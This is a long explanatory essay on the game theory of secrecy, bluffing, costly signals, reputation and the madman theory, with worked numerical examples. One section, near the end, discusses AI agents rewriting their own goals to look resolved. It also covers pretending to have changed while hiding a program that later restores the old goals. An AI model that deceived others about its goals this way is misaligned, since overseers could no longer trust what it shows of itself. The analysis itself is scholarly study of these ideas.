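Clifton also notes that agents may not disclose because they can't. Finding out how willing an agent is to fight may require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do, or the agent may be unable to hold the other side to its conditions. Clifton adds that time pressure could matter for advanced AI systems. Opaque systems might be able to design more transparent successors, but if the work is slow and difficult, a system that tries could fall critically behind its rivals.

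### A test for full disclosure

Even when disclosure is free, silence reveals what an agent is hiding only if observers can attribute the silence to a suitable type, which Hagenbach and colleagues call a worst-case type. Their test for full disclosure depends on whether such a type exists.

Let *v*(*s*|*t*) be the payoff to an agent of type *t* when everyone else is convinced that it is type *s* and it takes full advantage of their mistake. Type *t* wants to pass for *s* if *v*(*s*|*t*) is greater than *v*(*t*|*t*), its payoff when others know the truth. A worst-case type in a set is one that no other member of the set wants to pass for. Agents can sustain full disclosure if every set of types consistent with a statement contains a worst-case type, and each type has its own piece of evidence that rules out every type that wants to pass for it.

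The five levels of harm pass this test, but the fort with one weak wall fails it because its types form a loop. When there is a loop, adding a new way to communicate can destroy an equilibrium in which everyone disclosed, if the new statement covers exactly the types in the loop.

The test has an exception, because it assumes that observers attribute an unexpected statement to a single type. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example in which an adviser knows which of two policies is better but has a hidden bias towards one of them. There is no worst-case type, but the adviser may still reveal everything, provided that the listener prefers the status quo to choosing a policy at random and the adviser dislikes the status quo more than either policy. Similarly, a target that can't guess what a silent threatener is hiding could still force it to reveal this by breaking off talks, if that would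 hurt every type of threatener more than the truth would.

### Looking weak before a fight

An agent that wants to look strong while it bargains may want to look weak when the fighting starts. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) uses this tension to explain how China entered the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying the country. China might have deterred them by moving an army in openly. Instead, its troops moved in secretly along mountain roads, hid during the day, and had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. In late November, American commanders estimated that they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", when there were more than 300,000. On 24 November, General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected would bring the troops home by Christmas,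 and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

Schelling found China's behavior hard to explain, because a hidden army cannot deter anyone. Slantchev answers that an exposed army would have been vulnerable to American air power, and that a warning might have led the United States to fight harder, so a failed attempt at deterrence would have left China worse off than not trying.

In his model, a challenger that may be strong or weak makes a demand. Its opponent can accept the demand, fight, or prepare and then fight. Suppose the prize is worth 100, fighting takes 5 from each side's payoff, preparing takes 10 from the opponent's, and the challenger's chances of winning are as follows:

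| | Opponent unprepared | Opponent prepared |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong challenger** | 90% | 60% |
| **Weak challenger** | 20% | 15% |

Preparing for a fight is worthwhile for the opponent only if the challenger is strong. If the opponent were sure of that, it would concede up to 75. But if it usually accepted demands of 75, weak challengers would make them too. In one equilibrium, it refuses such a demand 88% of the time, prepares, and fights. A strong challenger can instead demand 39, as weak ones do. The opponent refuses this demand 40% of the time and fights unprepared. A strong challenger gets about 57 on average from either demand, so it is willing to make either. If half of all challengers are strong, the strong ones feign weakness by demanding 39 a quarter of the time.

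The worst-case-type test can fail here because each type of challenger wants to pass for the other, so the opponent can't infer either type from silence. A weak challenger gets 25 if its opponent knows the truth, but 75 if it can pass for strong. A strong challenger gets 75 by proving its strength, but it could get 85 (90% of 100, less 5) by attacking without warning if its opponent were sure it was weak. In general, the strong type wants to look weak when surprise is worth more than a deal would save. Here surprise is worth 30, while a deal saves 20 in both sides' fighting costs and the opponent's preparation.

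This assumes that the challenger can strike before its opponent becomes suspicious. In Slantchev's model, the opponent sees the demand before deciding whether to prepare, so a demand bold enough to provoke a refusal would also warn the opponent. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that this model would have no risk of war if the challenger could prove its strength safely. A strong challenger would then demand 75 and get it, instead of averaging 57. So the feints in the model occur only because showing strength is risky.

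The Korean case fits the model but can't confirm it. Slantchev accepts that by November, without open Soviet backing for China, war may have been unavoidable. If so, China gave up nothing by hiding its strength. He rejects the view that China's leaders simply wanted to fight.

Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable, because an opponent with more to lose from being unprepared will prepare as a precaution. Deception makes it harder for the deceiver to learn, since a state that has made its rival confident can't treat that confidence as evidence that its own expectations are wrong.

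Slantchev argues that the same conflict between proving strength and hiding it arises whenever a threat might prompt countermeasures that weaken it. For example, criminals who prove to a hospital that they can break into its network may show it which flaw to fix. For this reason, he suggests, democracies may do worse in crises, since their public debates reveal how resolved they are. Other scholars have argued that this openness helps democracies by making their threats believable.

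#### When both strong and weak refuse free proof

Lindsey describes a case in which an army proved its strength to an enemy without weakening its own position. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had turned down several demands to surrender and wanted to see for himself that resistance was hopeless. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered. The surrounded garrison could do little with this knowledge except give up, whereas Lindsey's model concerns opponents that could use what they learn to fight better.

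In a simplified version, an attacker can take an ordinary route that everyone knows about or an alternative whose quality only the attacker knows. The defender can guard one route, which halves the attacker's chance of success there.

| | Ordinary route, unguarded / guarded | Alternative route, unguarded / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong attacker** | 40% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| **Weak attacker** | 40% / 20% | 20% / 10% |

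If the defender knows the attacker is strong, it guards the alternative route, and the attacker wins 40% of the time. If it knows the attacker is weak, it guards the ordinary route, and the attacker wins 20% of the time. If it thinks one attacker in three is strong, it does equally well guarding either route. If it then guards each half the time, a strong attacker that keeps its strength secret wins 60% of the time by taking the alternative route, and a weak one wins 30% by taking the ordinary route.

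Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and a fight costs each side 5. Lindsey assumes that after a disclosure the two sides settle and share equally what they save by not fighting. A strong attacker would then get 40 by disclosing and 55 by fighting an uninformed defender. A weak attacker would get 20 by disclosing and 25 by fighting. Both therefore prefer to hide their strength and fight, even though proving it would cost them nothing. The defender can't tell which type it faces, so it would have to offer 55 to be sure of avoiding a fight. It won't, because it loses only 45 on average by fighting.

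The Allied landings in the Second World War illustrate both types of secret. In 1944 the Allies could land at Normandy, which had no deep-water port, partly because they had developed mobile harbors that the Germans didn't know about. If the Allies had proved that the plan was feasible, the Germans would have known where to put their defenses. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic alternative to invading Sicily, but they persuaded the Germans that a large army was ready to attack Greece, and the Germans moved some forces away from Sicily.

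If Lindsey is right, overestimating an opponent can cause war, just as underestimating it can, because a defender may weaken its real defenses by guarding against attacks that could never succeed. Weak attackers also fight, so willingness to fight no longer proves strength.

### Uncertainty created on purpose

In the examples so far, agents start with private information, but states can also create uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies two states that begin with no private information and decide how much to arm before they bargain. In a large class of models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori, too, find a peaceful equilibrium if states can reveal their arms perfectly.

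*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that ambiguity can survive even when inspections are error-free and cost almost nothing. In its model, a big power faces a small country that may have tried to build advanced weapons. The big power may be a hawk, which always attacks, a dove, which never does, or an opportunist, which wants to attack only if the small country is unarmed. The small country is probably normal but may be "crazy", which here means that it values the weapons more and might share them with terrorists.

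An unarmed small country refuses inspection because opportunists would attack if they knew it was unarmed. An armed one could deter opportunists by showing its weapons, but inspectors can verify only the weapons, not the country's character. A big power may therefore reason that a crazy country has more to gain by displaying its weapons, and attack before terrorists can get hold of them. To avoid this, the armed country refuses inspection too, so refusing doesn't reveal whether a country is armed.

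Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this model, and in it the small country always tries to arm, because the big power would know if it were unarmed. Under ambiguity, the big power's doubt gives an unarmed country some protection, so a normal country will sometimes go without weapons if they are expensive enough. At a high enough price, every type of big power prefers ambiguity, including opportunists, who would otherwise like to know when it is safe to attack. At lower prices, some opportunists prefer inspections. The small country can lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when it is armed.

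Baliga and Sjöström apply this reasoning to Iraq before 2003 and to Israel's policy of neither displaying nor denying nuclear weapons. They also cite a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that ambiguity protected his country, because the United States might act if the weapons were confirmed. Having two enemies can strengthen the motive. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Revealing either weakness or growing strength could provoke an attack, so under some conditions the country does best to keep its capacity ambiguous.

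Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a different conclusion about openness. In their model, peace prevails when a state's decision to arm is perfectly transparent, because the threat of a preventive war deters it from arming. When a state could arm undetected, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it has. The two models seem to disagree because they give the big power different motives. In Debs and Monteiro's model, states attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, so a state can make itself safer by showing that it has not armed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, opportunists attack countries because they are unarmed, so the same evidence would put a country in danger.

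Secrecy can also lead others to assume too much strength or hostility. In an essay on intelligence failures in the Pacific War, Ben-Ami Shillony argues that a country that doesn't know its rival's abilities and intentions assumes the worst and acts on it. Secrecy may help a country win battles but start the war it was supposed to prevent. Unravelling depends on observers treating silence as a sign of weakness, but frightened observers may treat it as a sign of danger. A weak agent that wants to deter an attack may welcome this, unless the observers strike first.

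### What people infer from silence

Even when silence should give an agent away, people may not draw the inference. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin studied senders who could disclose verifiable information or withhold it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports that receivers in these experiments were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, so senders disclosed too little. It adds that other researchers have found that disclosure is also incomplete outside the laboratory, with nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants.

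Unravelling can stop partway if B is too trusting. In the example with five levels of harm, suppose B pays any silent A 25 because it doesn't think hard enough about who stays silent. An A that can do only 10 or 20 then does better to say nothing until B learns. This is a stronger case for secrecy among people than among highly capable agents, because an agent that reasons well should correct B's mistake. Expensive proof, innocent silence and loops of types would still protect secrets from a perfect reasoner.

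Better reasoning may not make agents more transparent if they can bind themselves to silence. Fréchette and colleagues ran an experiment in which senders could publicly commit to a disclosure policy before learning what they would have to disclose. An example with threats shows why such a policy can benefit a threatener. Suppose one threatener in three is committed and the rest are bluffing, the demand is fixed at 25, and the harm would cost B 50. B pays if it thinks the threat is at least 50% likely to be real. If every committed threatener proves that it is committed, a third of threateners collect.

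Suppose instead that a threatener, before it knows whether it will be able to commit, binds itself to a different rule. It will stay silent if it is committed, and if it is not, it will admit that it is bluffing half the time and otherwise stay silent. Half of the silent threateners are then committed, which is just enough to make B pay, so the two-thirds of threateners who stay silent collect. A threatener that turns out to be committed would like to prove it, but the rule forbids this. B can't take silence as a sign of weakness, because committed threateners have promised to be silent too. A government might adopt a rule of never commenting on its weapons for the same reason.

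The gain from secrecy depends on the demand being fixed. If a committed threatener could use proof to raise its demand to almost 50, it would earn just as much on average by being open. In the experiment, where the receiver had only two actions, greater power to commit led senders to reveal less verifiable information, as the theory predicts. Some senders didn't take advantage of that power and revealed more than they should have.

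### Showing some of it, or showing it on conditions

Clifton's reply to several of these problems is that an agent can reveal some information and withhold the rest. This works when the agent can separate out the dangerous information, as when a state shows how many missiles it has but not where they are. The small country in Baliga and Sjöström's model has a different problem, because even if it shows only its weapons, it changes what the big power believes about the country's character, and the country can't prove what its character is.

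Conditional disclosure works well with Lindsey's attackers. Suppose the defender binds itself, before learning which attacker it faces, to pay 60 to one that proves it is strong and 30 to one that proves it is weak. Either attacker gains 5 compared with fighting in secret, and the defender pays 40 on average instead of losing 45. Without the binding promise, the defender would learn which route to guard and then offer a strong attacker only 40. The small country could also safely accept inspections if the big power were bound not to attack when inspections showed the country was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström observe that a big power that forgoes inspections achieves something similar, since it can't single out unarmed countries without knowing which they are.

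So if agents can make such promises, they can avoid much of the waste that secrecy causes. The promises are less useful to an agent that profits from secrecy without wasting anything, like the high-cost B in the first example. When *q* is 30%, that B keeps 30 because A can't tell it from a low-cost one. It can't gain by disclosing on any terms that would also benefit A.

A can still get the information if low-cost Bs can prove that their cost is low. It can commit to demanding 69 from any B that provides this proof and 100 from every other B. A low-cost B then offers proof because it keeps 31 instead of 30, and the high-cost B loses everything it had been keeping. The reward of 1 restarts the unravelling that had stalled and raises the average amount A receives from 70 to about 78.

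Before it learns its own cost, B could prevent this by committing never to disclose. It would then keep 30 every time, instead of an average of about 22 under A's scheme. Since A can commit to rewarding openness and B can commit to ruling it out, the outcome may depend on which commits first.

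## The case for pretending to be resolved

An agent that keeps quiet about its resolve leaves others to guess. It can also try to mislead them by threatening harm it would never inflict. Whether this bluff benefits the agent depends largely on how many of the agents making the same threat would carry it out.

### Two bluffs for every real threat

Suppose a threatener demands 10 from its target. If the target yields, it loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If the target resists, the threatener can back down, in which case it loses 5 and the target loses nothing, or it can carry out the threat and do the target 30 in harm. A resolved threatener loses only 2 by carrying out the threat, so it does. An unresolved threatener would lose 12, so it backs down.

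A target that resists therefore loses 30 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. The target will yield only if at least a third of threats are real.

| Agents that are resolved | Unresolved agents that bluff | Threats that are real | How often targets yield | Average gain from a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | all | 40% | always | 10 |
| 20% | half | a third | a third of the time | 0 |
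| 2% | about 4% | a third | a third of the time | 0 |

When 40% of agents are resolved, targets do better to yield even if all the others bluff. This is no longer true when only 20% are resolved. If every unresolved agent bluffed, only a fifth of threats would be real, so targets would resist and each bluffer would lose 5. But if none bluffed, targets would believe every threat, and the first agent to bluff would win 10. In equilibrium, half of the unresolved agents bluff, which leaves targets indifferent between yielding and resisting. Targets yield a third of the time, so a bluffer wins 10 a third of the time and loses 5 otherwise, for an average gain of zero.

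Bluffing therefore works only if some agents really are resolved. When fewer than a third are, targets will yield only if there are at most two bluffs for every real threat. If no agent were resolved, no target would yield.

The ratio of bluffs to real threats depends only on what the target stands to lose, so harsher penalties for failed bluffs don't change it, as long as a bluffer would still rather back down than inflict the harm. If a bluffer lost 10 instead of 5 by backing down, there would still be two bluffs for every real threat, but targets would yield half the time. If they yielded less often, nobody would bluff, and targets would then have no reason to resist.

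Bluffing hurts resolved agents. When 20% of agents are resolved, a resolved agent wins 10 a third of the time and otherwise has to inflict the harm, for an average gain of 2. If nobody bluffed, it would gain 10 every time. When 40% are resolved, bluffers don't reduce what it gets from a demand of 10, but they stop it from demanding much more. In both cases, resolved agents have reason to prove that they are resolved.

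### Fighting early to avoid fighting later

An unresolved agent that faces many targets can also carry out a threat at a loss so that later targets will believe its threats. The economist Reinhard Selten found a problem with this plan and illustrated it with a chain of stores that threatens a price war against any competitor that opens in one of its towns.

Suppose a different competitor in each town decides in turn whether to enter. The chain gains 2 if the competitor stays out, gains nothing if they share the town, and loses 1 if it fights a price war. The competitor gains 0.5 if they share the town, loses 0.5 in a price war, and gets nothing if it stays out. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the competitor, foreseeing this, enters. Nothing the chain does in the second-to-last town can change that, so it shares there too. The same reasoning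 applies to every earlier town, so no competitor should expect a price war, however many the chain has already fought.

Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) showed that a slight doubt about the chain's motives overturns this conclusion. Suppose competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars. If an unresolved chain shares a town, it reveals that it is unresolved, and every later competitor enters. When many towns remain, the chain does better to fight and lose 1 than to end up sharing all of them. Competitors know this and stay out, so the chain rarely has to fight.

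The pretence keeps competitors out until three towns are left, so a chain with 100 towns keeps the first 97 without a price war. The next competitor enters, and an unresolved chain fights it a third of the time. If the chain fights, the competitor after that puts the chance that it enjoys price wars at 25%. If that competitor also enters and the chain fights again, the last competitor puts the chance at 50%. In the last town, an unresolved chain always shares.

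The chance of real resolve needed to keep competitors out halves with each extra town. With more than ten towns left, one chance in a thousand is enough. A bluffer that makes only one threat needs a third of all threats to be real, but the chain needs far less because it actually fights as part of its pretence. With these payoffs, though, a chain that is too impatient, valuing the next town at less than a third of the present one, gives in to the first competitor that enters.

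Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the point that the chain's reputation can survive even if every competitor knows the chain is unresolved, provided that they aren't sure the others know. Each competitor then expects the chain to fight to impress the rest. So an agent may still profit from a bluff that all its targets have seen through, unless each of them also knows that the others have.

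*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) models an established firm that always loses by fighting in any one market, but whose rivals suspect it might follow a fixed rule of fighting everyone. As this suspicion approaches zero, the chance that the firm has to fight also approaches zero, but the chance that it deters a rival does not. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors in the early twentieth century. They concede it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to discourage later entrants or just to beat the ones they faced.

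### When both sides may be stubborn

Targets can also pretend to be resolved. Kreps and Wilson found that their game became a drawn-out game of chicken when the competitor, too, might enjoy a fight. Abreu and Gul built a general theory of bargaining from this idea in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000).

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 100, and each loses 5% a week from delay. Each might be stubborn, meaning it always demands 60 and never accepts less. A stubborn agent need not be irrational in any broader sense, since an agent that had bound itself to demand 60 would behave the same way. A flexible agent can also demand 60 and pretend to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul prove that if the agents can make offers often enough, one that reveals its flexibility concedes almost at once, because the other has no reason to stop pretending. So each agent waits for the other to give in.

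If B concedes now, it gets 40. Waiting another week loses it 5% of that, or 2, but if A concedes in the meantime, B gets 60 instead of 40. B is therefore indifferent if there is a 10% chance each week that A will concede. If A were more likely to concede than this, B would hold out, and if A were less likely to, B would give in immediately. In general, if A demands a share *α*<sub>A</sub> of the prize, B demands *α*<sub>B</sub>, and B loses value at the rate *r*<sub>B</sub>, A must concede at the rate

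*λ*<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>A</sub>) / (*α*<sub>A</sub> + *α*<sub>B</sub> − 1).

The top of the fraction is what B loses by waiting, and the bottom is what B gains when A concedes. The same formula with the letters swapped gives B's rate.

Only flexible agents concede, so an agent that holds out looks more and more likely to be stubborn. With these numbers, the estimated chance that it is stubborn doubles about every seven weeks. If the chance starts at 5%, it reaches 10% after seven weeks, 50% after 23 and 100% after 30. An agent that is stubborn with probability *z* and concedes at rate *λ* takes *T* = −ln(*z*)/*λ* to establish its reputation fully.

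In equilibrium, both reputations must reach 100% at the same moment. If A's reputation got there first, a flexible B would give up as soon as it was sure that A was stubborn. A flexible A that expected this would stop conceding shortly beforehand, and B would then have no reason to wait. So the agent whose reputation grows more slowly must concede at the start with some probability. If it doesn't concede, its reputation jumps, which makes up the difference.

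Suppose A has a 5% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance. A would need 30 weeks to establish its reputation, and B would need 46. B therefore concedes immediately 80% of the time. If B holds out instead, its chance of being stubborn rises from 1% to 5%, matching A's. A flexible A gets 56 on average and a flexible B gets 40. A does much better because it is four percentage points more likely to be stubborn, even though both agents are almost certainly flexible. Holding out raises both chances by the same factor, so A would stay five times as likely to be stubborn if B didn't concede at the start.

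Pretending to be resolved is harder with a greedy demand. Suppose A demands 80, and B thinks this demand is just as likely as a smaller one to come from a stubborn agent. B would now get only 20 by conceding, so it loses little by waiting, and A must concede more slowly to keep B indifferent. A's reputation then grows more slowly too. A would need 120 weeks to establish it, against 92 for B, so A now has to concede at the start half the time. If A is flexible, it gets 40 on average, when it could have had 56 by demanding less. Impatience also weakens an agent, because its opponent must concede faster to make waiting worthwhile for it, and so builds a reputation sooner.

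If two equally matched agents each have a 5% chance of being stubborn and both demand 60, neither concedes at the start, and a flexible agent gets 40 on average. Delay wastes more than a fifth of the prize, even though the chance that they never agree is only one in 400. As the chances of stubbornness shrink to zero together, the waste disappears, but they still affect how the prize is divided. If the agents can choose among many possible demands, their shares end up inversely proportional to their impatience. An agent that loses 5% a week to delay would get two-thirds of the prize when bargaining with one that loses 10%.

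These results depend on which stubborn types people think they might face. Abreu and Gul give the example of an agent that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. Its opponent might offer the lower amount, and a flexible agent imitating it might then do better by rejecting the offer and revealing that it is flexible. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* adds agents that can credibly threaten to walk away because they can imitate stubborn types that would have to leave. If one side has this option, the agents reach an efficient deal, which favors the side that can influence the deadline.

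There is some evidence that people bargain this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added stubborn types to a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game, and subjects imitated the stubborn types.

### Signals that bluffers won't copy

Resolved agents can try to set themselves apart from bluffers by doing something a bluffer would not. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a state's leaders to do this. They can sink costs by spending resources in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

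In the bluffing game, sinking costs helps a resolved agent only if it values the concession more than bluffers do. Suppose targets yield to anyone who visibly burns a certain amount before making a threat. If the concession is worth 10 to both types, a bluffer would burn up to 10 to get it, so a resolved agent would have to burn at least 10 to deter bluffers and would gain nothing. If the concession is worth 25 to resolved agents and 10 to bluffers, a resolved agent can burn 10 and keep 15. Without the signal, it would average only 7 when a fifth of agents are resolved.

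An agent can tie its hands by promising to suffer a loss if it backs down, and it loses nothing by this if the target yields. A resolved agent doesn't intend to back down, so it can promise to suffer a loss of 20 if it does. But if an unresolved agent makes the same promise, it would lose 20 by backing down and only 12 by inflicting the harm, so it would now inflict the harm. A large enough penalty therefore makes a bluffer willing to carry out its threat instead of exposing the bluff.

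Fearon's model has equilibria in which leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by spending resources. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They avoid spending resources on a signal if the other side yields, but they can no longer back down with little penalty if it resists.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of signal. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the expense of running a military base abroad. Reducible costs come first, but the agent can recover some of them by carrying out its threat, like a deposit on ships needed for an invasion. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a threat more believable only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Real signals often combine several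 kinds. Quek notes that mobilizing troops, for example, costs money and also makes victory more likely, which gives a state more reason to fight.

### A reputation for honesty

An agent might instead build a record of never bluffing. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori treats diplomacy as cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make, between states that have repeated disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. That prospect can keep a state honest, so others can believe what it says.

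An example shows how severe the loss of trust has to be to deter bluffing. Suppose an agent is resolved in one dispute out of five, and half of its targets care so much that they would resist even a real threat. When the agent is resolved and believed, half the time the target gives in and the agent wins 10, and half the time the target resists and the agent loses 2 by carrying out the threat. Being believed is therefore worth 4 in those disputes, or 0.8 averaged over all disputes. If the agent bluffs a trusting target, it is equally likely to win 10 or to be exposed and lose 5, for an average gain of 2.5. If others ignore its threats for the next seven disputes after exposing it, it loses another 5.6, or 2.8 on average, which is more than bluffing gains. If they ignore its threats for only six, the average loss is 2.4, and the agent does better by bluffing.

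The chain of stores fights when it would rather not, to keep its reputation for toughness, whereas an honest agent gives way when it isn't resolved, so that others believe its threats when it is. Giving way builds a reputation for honesty only if some targets resist, because otherwise no bluff is ever exposed.

Honesty can also be a handicap. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. They always raid if the defender is known to lie. If it is known to be unable to lie, attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so it loses the castle half the time. If a raid does 10 units of damage and losing the castle does 30, the honest defender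 loses 15 on average, while the known liar loses 10.

### Bluffing among mantis shrimps

Some animals bluff even though their opponents have had many generations to adapt. Mantis shrimps are small crustaceans that use powerful appendages to fight over the sea-floor cavities they live in. They threaten opponents by raising their heads and spreading these appendages. A mantis shrimp that has just moulted has a soft skeleton and can't strike effectively or survive a fight. Yet according to the University of Rochester (1995), mantis shrimps rely on threats most when they are weakest, and often drive their opponents away.

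Biologists used to think that this kind of bluffing within a species couldn't last, because weak animals would threaten so often that others would learn to ignore all threats. Eldridge Adams, who watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps in Panama, built a mathematical model with Michael Mesterton-Gibbons to test this argument. In their model, communication could remain stable with both the strongest and the weakest animals making threats. Adams compared this to draw poker, in which players know their own hands but not their opponents', and sometimes do best to raise with a weak hand.

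The bluffing game has the same feature. Targets adapt until they can do no better, and they still yield a third of the time when few agents are resolved. A mantis shrimp that ignored every threat would drive out soft rivals but also get hurt by hard ones.

Like mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and American goldfinches bluff in aggressive encounters, according to *When honesty and cheating pay off*. Biologists often explain honest signals by the handicap principle, which says that a signal is reliable because weak animals don't have the resources to produce it. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that stable signals need only be honest on average, so some animals can cheat.

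Bluffing is harder when an opponent has better evidence of strength than the threat itself. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) points out that body size and real weapons are often reliable cues, whereas weapons used only for display can exaggerate an animal's strength. The mantis shrimp example shows that bluffing can persist after opponents adapt to it, but not what would happen if an opponent could inspect the bluffer's skeleton before deciding whether to leave.

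### Becoming resolved instead of feigning it

An agent that can rewrite its own goals might decide to be resolved, whereas a newly moulted mantis shrimp can't decide to have a hard skeleton. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 imagined an agent adding a desire for revenge to its goals and showing it to an opponent to deter an attack. An agent would make such a change if it expected the change to serve its present goals.

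In the bluffing game, an unresolved agent would often make itself resolved if it could. When 20% of agents are resolved, bluffing gains an unresolved agent nothing on average. Suppose it can give up 1 to change itself so that it would rather inflict the harm than back down, and its target can see the change. The target then yields, and the agent gains a net 9. Every other unresolved agent has the same reason to change, and if they all do, every threat is real. When 40% of agents are resolved, unresolved agents have less reason to change because bluffing already wins them 10 from every target. They would gain by changing only if proof of their resolve let them demand more.

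An agent would do better still if it kept its old goals but convinced others that it had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a program that later changes it back. They expect other agents to anticipate such tricks and demand evidence that is hard to fake, which may make pretending to change harder than changing.

An agent's ability to change itself also undermines a reputation for honesty. An agent caught lying could regain trust by making itself hate to lie again, so it has less to lose from being caught, and others have less reason to rely on its record. Miller and colleagues add that refusing to change could look suspicious. They compare it to a business negotiation in which anyone can cast a spell on themselves that forces them to tell the truth, and people distrust those who don't.

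Becoming resolved, like making other commitments, is dangerous because the target may also have committed itself. In the bluffing game, an agent that has changed itself can no longer limit its loss to 5 by backing down. If it meets a target that has bound itself never to yield, it loses 12 by its original standards, in addition to the 1 it lost by changing. Changing itself is better than making no threat only if fewer than about 41% of targets have bound themselves this way.

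## The case for seeming mad or unpredictable, and its record

A bluffer can pretend that it would rather carry out its threat than back down, or that it might carry out the threat even though doing so made no sense. According to the madman theory, a threatener does better if others think it irrational or unpredictable. The theory challenges the case for transparency, because a target that could read the threatener's decision rule would know whether the madness was real.

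### Two ways to seem mad

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a public lecture he gave in 1959, analyzes a game in which a victim can comply or resist and a threatener can punish or accept the result. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable even though punishing would hurt the threatener too. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. In his view, Hitler did the last by actually being irrational.

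Ellsberg gave another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", later that month. The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), calls it the first and most complete statement of the theory and finds two ideas in it. A blackmailer may seem unpredictable, so that the victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he may seem consistent and predictable but have abnormal payoffs, so that he might not care about the losses of a war, for example, or might see no value in anything short of total victory.

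Unpredictability is most useful when the threatened harm is enormous. Suppose the victim would lose 30 by giving in. A 1% risk of punishment will persuade the victim only if it would lose more than 3,000 from the punishment. If the harm is only 50, the blackmailer has to seem more than 60% likely to inflict it. Ellsberg therefore thought unpredictability worked best against a victim that would tolerate only a very small risk of war, as many would if the war might be nuclear. Abnormal payoffs can make a threat work whether the harm is large or small. A blackmailer who would rather inflict the harm than back down is certain to inflict it, so a harm of 31 is enough to extract 30.

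### When reason is a handicap

Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that being obviously rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them harder to threaten and better at threatening others, as when a patient threatens to cut a vein in his own arm. People can also give up part of their rationality on purpose, because it depends on ordinary things like a hearing aid, a reliable postal service and control of one's own money. Someone who expects extortion could break the hand he uses to sign checks, or ask a court to freeze his assets, so that he cannot pay. For the same reason, Schelling sees sense in an old English law that severely punished anyone who paid tribute to pirates.

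Schelling gives the example of voters who cast a secret ballot. They can't prove how they voted, so nobody can intimidate them. Someone who threatened them would never learn whether they had obeyed, and so couldn't base any punishment on how they voted. The voters would lose this protection if others could inspect their minds.

Most of Schelling's other devices work only if the other side knows about them. A broken hand protects its owner only from extortionists who know about it, and the law against tribute discourages only pirates who have heard of it. More generally, Schelling says that in games mixing conflict with common interest, players often want others to predict their behavior correctly. In games of pure conflict, such as poker, players randomize to avoid being predictable.

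Neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended playing the madman. Ellsberg wrote in his memoirs that he never thought the strategy remotely advisable, and he told McManus he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. Schelling explained why apparent irrationality can help in a conflict, but he did not urge governments to fake it.

### Threats with known odds

A threat can have an uncertain outcome even if the threatener hides nothing. Suppose A can harm B only by destroying a dam, which would cost B 200 and A 100. A demands 30. It builds a device that will destroy the dam with 30% probability if B refuses, and it lets B inspect the device. B then knows A's policy completely, though neither of them knows whether a refusal would destroy the dam. B expects to lose 60 by refusing, so it pays.

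Schelling explains why A might prefer this to a threat of certain destruction. Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size, such as when the message doesn't get through or the target can no longer comply. Suppose threats fail this way a quarter of the time.

| Chance that a refusal destroys the dam | Does B pay when it can? | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | −10 |
| 16% | yes | 18.5 |
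| 30% | yes | 15 |
| 100% | yes | −2.5 |

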